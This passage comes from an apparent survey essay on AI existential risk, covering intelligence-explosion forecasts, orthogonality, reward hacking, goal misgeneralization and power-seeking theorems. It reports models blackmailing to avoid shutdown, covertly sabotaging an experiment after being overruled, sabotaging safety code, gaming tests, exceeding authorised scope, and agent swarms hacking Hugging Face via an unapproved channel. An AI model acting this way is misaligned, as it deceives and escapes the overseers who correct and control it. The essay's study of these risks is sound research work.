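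Nobody has measured *e* directly. The paper estimates it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By its calculation, *e* reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. One point is the gap between two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which puts *e* at about 0.6. The paper argues that even this is probably too high, because engineers tend to overestimate the benefit and their labour is only one part of research.

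The loop was therefore probably too weak, on average, to sustain itself over that period. But the authors think it is getting stronger, and METR's later evidence suggests the same. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. A real doubling of research effort would pass the 15% threshold if it came from an improvement of fewer than four or five points, but self-reports cannot establish that this happened.

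A doubling of the pace does not settle the question either. Anthropic's chips, staff and revenue were all growing, and a loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify growth from other sources. Cotra's extrapolation depends on the stronger claim that each acceleration causes the next. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress could come in spurts, because AI may rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to check and then be held back by slower progress on everything else.

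Forecasts vary. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, so they are not directly comparable. In September, Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and others warned in a paper that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). The same month, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control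 very soon (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

### Limits of computing power and experiment

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 was used for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers would be waiting for experimental results. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large models, so better software might achieve little without more hardware. An attempt to measure whether extra research labour can make up for fewer experiments was inconclusive.

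This objection is strongest against an explosion driven by software alone. The world's stock of chips is also growing, and has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That growth could slow if developers run short of electricity or capital, or if local opposition continues. Opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If chips become the limit, AI would improve roughly as fast as companies can build and power them, and the transition would take years instead of months. That would delay the risk and give governments more time, but not remove it.

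### Slow adoption

New technologies often take decades to change an economy, as the "AI as Normal Technology" programme discussed later emphasises. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

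But the feedback loop needs only a few AI companies to adopt AI, not hospitals, banks or factories, and those companies have adopted it very quickly. Slow adoption elsewhere would still reduce the revenue that pays for chips and leave AI with less control over the physical economy, but it would delay the wider effects of AI much more than it would delay superintelligence. It could even leave governments less prepared, since AI might advance a long way inside laboratories before most people noticed a change in their own work.

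### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot reason and plan as people do. If he is right, AI that speeds up work on language models will only help researchers reach the limits of that approach sooner.

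The growth in time horizons counts against the strongest version of this view, because a software project that takes a person a whole day requires some planning. But Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the related possibility that "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code, will accelerate before the "broad" abilities that most valuable work requires. AI might then become superhuman at mathematics and programming while remaining poor at messier work or at finding fundamentally new ideas.

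LeCun's objection is to language models, and he does not claim that machines can never match people. If language models stall, researchers will look for another approach, with help from the AI they already have. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could quickly lead to broad progress. LeCun's objection is a good reason to doubt the shortest forecasts, but not to assume that AI won't far surpass humans in the decades that follow.

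### Thorstad's critique

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the fullest philosophical critique of the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that the idea requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, that this claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies it. He doubts that such growth would last because good ideas become harder to find, a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential step, and computers face physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. In his later paper on power-seeking, Thorstad lists this work among the challenges to Carlsmith's first premise.

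Much of the evidence supports him. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. Their figures for AI imply that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, so steady gains require exponential growth in computing power. Research done by AI also shows diminishing returns. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, after human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each model could spend up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people.

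These arguments show that Good was wrong to treat the explosion as certain, but they don't rule it out. The growth model already includes diminishing returns as *b*, and the open question is whether *a* and *e* are large enough to outweigh them. After Thorstad wrote, METR found that progress at one leading developer had roughly doubled in speed. This is the kind of evidence he asked for, although it covers only one year at one company.

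If Thorstad is right, the case for an abrupt transition fails, and so does much of the argument that institutions will have no time to react. Superintelligence could still arrive through ordinary progress. Even in the fading case in the table, software becomes a thousand times better within a lifetime. The risk from superintelligence would disappear only if progress stopped at a ceiling close to human ability, as in Walsh's example of a system that never doubles its intelligence. AlphaGo Zero showed that no such ceiling exists in Go, but one game is weak evidence about intelligence in general. A ceiling slightly above human ability would not defeat Carlsmith's argument, which does not require superintelligence.

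## Whether advanced AI would have goals that conflict with ours

An AI system far more capable than people would pose little threat if its goals reliably matched those of its makers. The case for existential risk therefore requires a reason to expect misalignment. MIRI considers misalignment very likely, while Carlsmith assigned a probability of only 40% to his premise about the difficulty of alignment. Philosophers have argued mostly about whether a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence about whether training is likely to produce such goals.

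### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Since this skill can serve any end, he thinks a highly intelligent machine could aim only to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

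The thesis concerns intelligence, not rationality in any fuller sense. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be unable to understand them and still be very good at planning.

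Current training methods offer the thesis some support. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* points out that developers who use reinforcement learning can choose almost any reward and train a system to become very good at obtaining it. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect rewards by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a superintelligence's much broader abilities could also come from training on almost any reward. If they could not, we could infer something about its goals from its abilities.

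Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that bad goals are possible. A skilled surgeon could in principle want patients dead, but a patient can't infer from this how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that advocates defend the modest claim about possibility and then write as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely. This is a fair criticism of some popular versions of the argument. But if the thesis is true, we can't rely on intelligence alone to guarantee good behaviour.

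Bostrom also thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, was more likely than one with human-like values because it would be easier to build. He wrote this before developers trained large language models on human writing, and this claim is much less obvious now.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its advocates claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. When they claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two together do not show that superintelligent AI is an existential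 risk.

They think the argument fails whichever sense of "intelligence" it uses. People can reflect on their goals, sometimes on moral grounds, and change them, so a system with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same. A system with purely instrumental intelligence might never question its goal, but it might also resemble a chess program, which has no information about anything beyond the board and poses no threat.

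Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved AlphaGo. People who fear such a system suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they do not suppose it could conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a system that can think far enough beyond the game to consider bribery could not also consider whether winning is worthwhile.

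Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A system with this kind of intelligence could think about ethics, but it would judge any alternative goal by its present one, because it has no other standard. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, so it would normally keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker unless it changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because changing its goal would result in more paperclips.

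Dung adds that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to follow its own advice. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel some motivation not to do it. Dung answers that even if this is true, it would not protect anyone, because a machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Its statement would just not count as a sincere moral judgement.

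These replies address the objection that the argument depends on an ambiguity, but they assume an agent with a clear and fixed final goal. Häggström accepts that humans may have no such goals, and thinks we revise our aims partly because we don't know what they are. An AI system trained on human writing and then on a wide mixture of tasks might be just as unclear about its aims, and reflection could then change them.

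A machine that works out its own ethics could still come into conflict with people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept those arguments.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more promising argument for optimism, which Dung discusses. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so systems with broad abilities would tend to acquire moral ones too. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it concerns what training is likely to produce, not what is possible, and only evidence about real systems can test it.

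### How training can produce the wrong goal

As Carlsmith noted, developers do not directly control the goals of modern AI systems. Training strengthens whatever tendencies score well on some measure. A system can acquire an unwanted goal because the measure is flawed, or because the system learns a different goal that scores equally well on a correct measure.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give an example of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a flawed measure of success. A utility company uses an AI agent to maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that its software still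 passes the tests. Its score is excellent, but it has created a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The standard example of a correct measure teaching the wrong goal comes from Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had learned to run to the right, and it pursued that goal competently, still avoiding obstacles. This result also weakens Dung's argument that current training methods support orthogonality, because he assumes that the reward determines the system's goal.

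Developers can often correct a flawed measure once they see what it leads to. The coin problem is harder to notice because the system behaves as intended until its circumstances change. To prevent it, developers must think in advance of other goals the system might learn, and train it in situations where those goals and the intended one lead to different behaviour.

### Why competence could be the danger

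Most known examples of reward hacking are harmless. Marklund and colleagues ask under what conditions a flawed measure would lead to catastrophe. In their model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complicated to write down in full, so the designer gives the agent a simplified score. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The score is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. Such scores are attractive because a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

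One definition of catastrophe compares two agents. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies on the floor, so the world stays about as good as it was. The second is extremely capable but maximises a score unrelated to anything the designer wants. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, which the designer would value at close to zero. An agent's performance is catastrophic if the designer would value the outcome below a chosen threshold between these two.

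Their main theorem states how much information about the designer's preferences the score must contain if the capable agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T, B)

T is the safety threshold. B is the average value that the capable agent achieves with an unrelated score, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ, and it grows without limit as B approaches zero. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, any one good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the designer has to specify roughly 1/p alternatives.

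If T is 0.5 and B is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the score must then contain at least 4 million bits of information, or half a megabyte, which is easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are far more extreme. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. The theorem's practical importance depends on these rough guesses.

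The argument also depends on strong assumptions. The basic theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so an agent that learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Neural networks generalise much better than that. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed could still be enormous. They also assume that the designer fixes the score before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that kept asking people what they wanted might avoid the problem, and Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this approach.

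Today's language models may not fit the theoretical model either, because developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so it does not explicitly maximise a score when people use it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether such a system might behave as if it did.

Under the theorem's conditions, the danger comes from competence. An incompetent agent in charge of the grid could hardly get its software changes accepted, so it would be unlikely to cause a disaster. A highly competent agent can find plans that nobody considered, including some that score very well because they exploit something the designer left out. Safe behaviour by a weak system would therefore be poor evidence that a stronger system with the same objective would be safe.

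A third theorem shows that a limited agent can do better than an ignorant one, even if its score contains very little information about the designer's preferences. Developers already limit their systems this way when they keep a model close to its original version or end training early. But these limits reduce the benefits of AI, so a company under pressure from competitors may be reluctant to impose them.

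Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Patching would be enough if people could always recover from a failure and learn from it, but prominent optimists and pessimists disagree about whether they can. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that Yann LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but differ about how quickly abilities will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable.

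### Do language models already understand human values?

Current language models rarely make the mistake often featured in older discussions, where a machine takes an instruction literally because nobody told it what else people care about. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what is good, harmful or fair, and developers can tell them in ordinary language how to behave. That writing might also supply much of the information that Marklund and colleagues' theorem requires. Bostrom thought that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and learning from human writing could have a similar but weaker effect.

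This is a serious reason for optimism, because it is easier to train a system to pursue a goal that it already understands. But Dung's distinction between moral knowledge and moral motivation applies here too. A system can understand what people want without being motivated to act on it, just as a successful fraudster understands the victim's wishes very well but acts against them.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not reliably act on what they understand. In one simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant to a founder who was closing his company. In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and deleted the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, though it refused to forge board minutes. GPT-5.5 was able to recognise the problem with the figure, because in another run of the same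 scenario it saw that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. In the first run it failed by obeying a dishonest user, which is not evidence that it had a hostile goal of its own.

### Experiments on current models

The best-known evidence of models acting against their operators comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing this behaviour in its own models.

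In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information. They then trained the models to reason about a written set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

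Another Anthropic study found that reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success, can lead to broader misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

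The 2026 study by Lynch and colleagues tested newer models. In its main scenario, an AI agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment because it would stop another model from reporting on its own inner states, and the project leader overrules the objection. An AI auditor ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5 classified the results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models did not interfere secretly in any of their 200 runs. However, each model had between 2 and 13 runs, out of 20, in which it interfered without permission but told the team.

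Optimists can point to the 200 runs without secret sabotage, since a model that admits what it has done gives people a chance to correct it. But the models in this scenario acted on an apparently moral concern for another AI system, rather than an arbitrary goal like making paperclips. Even if training gives a system moral concerns, as Railton's argument suggests it might, the system could still override the people in charge of it.

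### How much contrived tests can show

These experiments are artificial, and critics reasonably doubt that they reveal much about ordinary use. Researchers write scenarios that make bad behaviour tempting, and a model may treat an implausible story as fiction. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they adjusted the sabotage scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may only mean that they did not find the situation most likely to make it misbehave. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and these percentages do not estimate how often AI agents sabotage or blackmail people in practice.

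The tests show what models can do under pressure, but they don't measure how often models would do it in ordinary use. It is also unclear whether models misbehave because they recognise a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether suspecting a test made sabotage more likely.

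Anthropic's 2025 study found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. Artificial tests can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Incidents have also occurred outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. An attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused far more concern.

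Developers' own assessments of their newest models have been mixed. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) that rated it "low" for misalignment. This is encouraging, although Anthropic was judging its own product and the rating applies to only one model. The same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

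OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because a company does not lightly give up the release of a major product. It shows that one of the leading developers could not yet make its most advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, respect the limits the company had set. The model need not have had hostile goals, since a system might exceed its authority merely because it pursues a task too persistently. OpenAI found the problem before the public release, as a careful developer should, but pre-release testing will become less reliable if models get better at recognising tests.

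## Whether misaligned AI would seek power and could take it

A misaligned system would take control of humanity's future only if it tried to gain power over people and succeeded. A system could have good reason to want power but no means of getting it, though discussions of AI risk often treat the attempt and its success as one claim. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report thought success much less likely than the attempt.

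### Why power is useful for most goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom adopted the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. In his version of instrumental convergence, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

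Self-preservation is the standard example of an aim that helps with most other goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats Stuart Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The robot therefore has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't fear death. Similarly, a machine that wants paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, since it should expect fewer paperclips if someone changes it. Money, information and computing power also help with most projects, and Tarsney suggests that many or all of these aims are forms of power.

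Bostrom acknowledged that because a software agent can copy itself, it may not mind losing one copy if others continue with the same goal. He added that it may even change its own goal, for instance to convince partners that it will keep a bargain. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. One reply is that developers will probably still build agents that judge the future by the agents' current values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that doesn't.

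### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom relied on informal examples like these. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published one of the earliest mathematical models of power-seeking, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021, introduced the model that most later theorems have built on. In it, an agent moves between states of its environment, each with its own reward, and follows the plan that earns the most reward.

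Suppose an agent must choose between an end state, A, and a junction that leads to three others, B, C and D. It will stay for good in whichever end state it reaches, so only that state's reward matters in the long run. If the four rewards are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so the junction is the better choice with probability 3/4. If A stands for being switched off, the agent will usually avoid it, even though it places no value on survival or on having options.

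Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, which is the average highest reward in three draws.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on A in 6 of them and beyond the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the guaranteed share that favours avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters in a toy environment with a shutdown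 state.

The effect grows with the number of options. If the junction led to 999 end states, it would be the better choice 99.9% of the time. In Pac-Man, immediate death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make staying alive optimal, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

The result depends on the agent being patient. Suppose that rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the agent halves the value of anything that takes one step longer to reach. It would then choose the junction only if the best of B, C and D were more than twice as good as A, which has a probability of only 3/8. For this reason, the theorem about end states covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

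Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assume optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, but trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings. They count every rearrangement of rewards equally, although developers are more likely to specify some than others. They conjecture that power-seeking agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but have no theorem about when such agents disempower anyone else. They also write that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", which leaves open whether the agents could.

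### Whether keeping options open means seeking power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the reasoning behind the small case. In one of his examples, an agent can take each day's prize or wait for the next, and the game ends when it takes one. If the agent's desires are random, it will very probably decline the first prize, because it is unlikely to want that prize more than all the later ones. But Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival, resources or power.

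He imagines an agent that can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires that picks a complete plan and sticks to it will probably play, because only one of its many possible plans takes the safe option at once. Playing leads to more possible choices but risks the agent's life. Eliminating humanity might not preserve an agent's options, since people create many of the decisions it faces.

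Gallow finds only two other biases. An agent with random desires tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, and in many simple cases it tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees it will pick the first prize. If it values the three possible outcomes independently, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. The second bias supports one item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either.

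Gallow also objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, it would be irrational for a machine sent to fetch milk as quickly as possible to stop and accumulate resources.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that people's ability to override a system is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. The argument starts from premises about persistence and needs no assumption about how likely different goals are, so it avoids one of Gallow's criticisms. But the paper concedes that the size of the resulting incentive to avoid being overridden is an open question, and a tiny incentive would not be worrying.

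Tarsney offers a partial defence. He shows that without some knowledge of an agent's goals, no measure of power can rank all the options it might face. For example, whether more money is better than more information depends on what the agent wants. Absolute power is different, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favourite. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This connects the two premises, because keeping the chance of a successful takeover low also weakens the reason to attempt one.

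One weakness of the roulette example is that its agent has random desires about possible histories, so it is as likely to favour its own death in the third round as any other ending. But developers don't choose systems at random, and they have strong reasons to select ones that stay running until they finish a task. Training for usefulness could supply the extra assumptions that Gallow says the argument lacks, but it could also make a system unwilling to harm people.

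### How much power an agent would want

David Thorstad accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that power is useful to many agents. In his 2026 paper, he distinguishes this from the claim that they will pursue power, and both from the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last claim supports the argument for existential risk. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people seek to rule the world, and he thinks most would dislike the prospect even if they could succeed.

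Defenders can answer that Thorstad's scruples stop him, and that a badly misaligned system might not have any. He replies that this needs its own argument. A system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it poses no threat. To show that misaligned systems would disempower humanity, defenders must show that these systems would have very little objection to doing so, or that some other goal would outweigh their objection.

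Thorstad also argues that the theorem would be easy to defeat if it described a real danger. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of rewards favour going there, so developers could contain an agent by offering it Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is little different from being switched off, we can predict little about its behaviour from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

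This is a strong objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect the coffee example. A robot that wants to deliver coffee can't do so from Dreamland or while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid both. The informal argument applies to any agent with a goal it can't achieve after shutdown, but it doesn't show how strongly the agent would resist.

### The argument from how systems are trained

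Thorstad's most important objection is that we can learn little from rearranging rewards about what developers will build. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements would make a crime his highest-valued option, but adding them doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, the huge number of harmful things an AI system could do doesn't make it likely that training will produce a system that tries to do them.

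Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls a related difficulty the "wise fool problem". The theorems are about agents clever enough to overcome human opposition, but they model those agents with a simple form of reinforcement learning that captures only part of how people think. In his 2026 paper, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

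To bring the theory closer to real systems, Turner and Tadepalli argued that many ways of making decisions are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their settings redirects them towards different outcomes. This property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, even in agents that are far from optimal. The result answers the objection that no real system is perfectly optimal, but it is still based on counting possible settings and doesn't establish which ones training will produce.

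Tarsney's defence is more modest. If agents with most goals tend to seek power, developers can't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. This puts some burden on developers but leaves open how hard the training is, and Tarsney himself is unsure. A conversation with GPT-4o doesn't settle the question, because a model can describe the right action and then do something else, as happened in the experiments on misaligned goals.

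The critics are right that no theorem shows that AI systems will probably seek to disempower humanity. But a few capable systems with ambitious goals and weak scruples might be enough to create the danger, even if most possible goals and most deployed systems wouldn't lead to such an attempt. How likely developers are to produce such systems is an empirical question, and AI systems' behaviour in long, unsupervised tasks is better evidence than their answers in conversation.

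### The attack on Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provided such evidence. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Gulf News listed the incident among the reasons for heightened fears of rogue AI.

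METR investigated independently and published its findings in August. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents in an evaluation of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

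The agents' apparent aim concerned a single test and would not have required lasting control over anyone, so this was not an attempt to take over. The evaluation also called for hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems. An agent answering customers' letters might never consider breaking into one.

The attack does, however, fit the modest form of instrumental convergence. Hundreds of agents worked together to take access that nobody had given them because it was useful for an ordinary goal. The attack also makes GPT-4o's polite refusal less reassuring. But because the goal was so limited, the attack provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems would pursue power to the catastrophic degree that Thorstad describes.

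### Whether a takeover could succeed

A takeover would be easiest for a system with a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a small lead could become decisive depends largely on how quickly AI improves. In the earlier invented growth example, where the first doubling of software takes a year, suppose one developer is six months ahead of a rival on the same path. If progress accelerates, the leader's software is 1.8 times as good as the rival's after two years and about 50 times as good after 40 months. If progress fades, it is about 1.3 times as good after two years and 1.2 times as good after 40 months. Even software 50 times as good would not give the leader 50 times as much power, because the leader would still have to turn it into money, weapons or control of other people's machines.

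An AI system would have advantages in trying to take power. It could work much faster than people and without rest. With enough chips, it could run thousands of copies of itself, and copies that shared a goal might trust one another more than human conspirators do. The July attack showed that agents can coordinate in large numbers without permission. But each copy needs computing power, and a large unexplained demand for chips and electricity is hard to hide.

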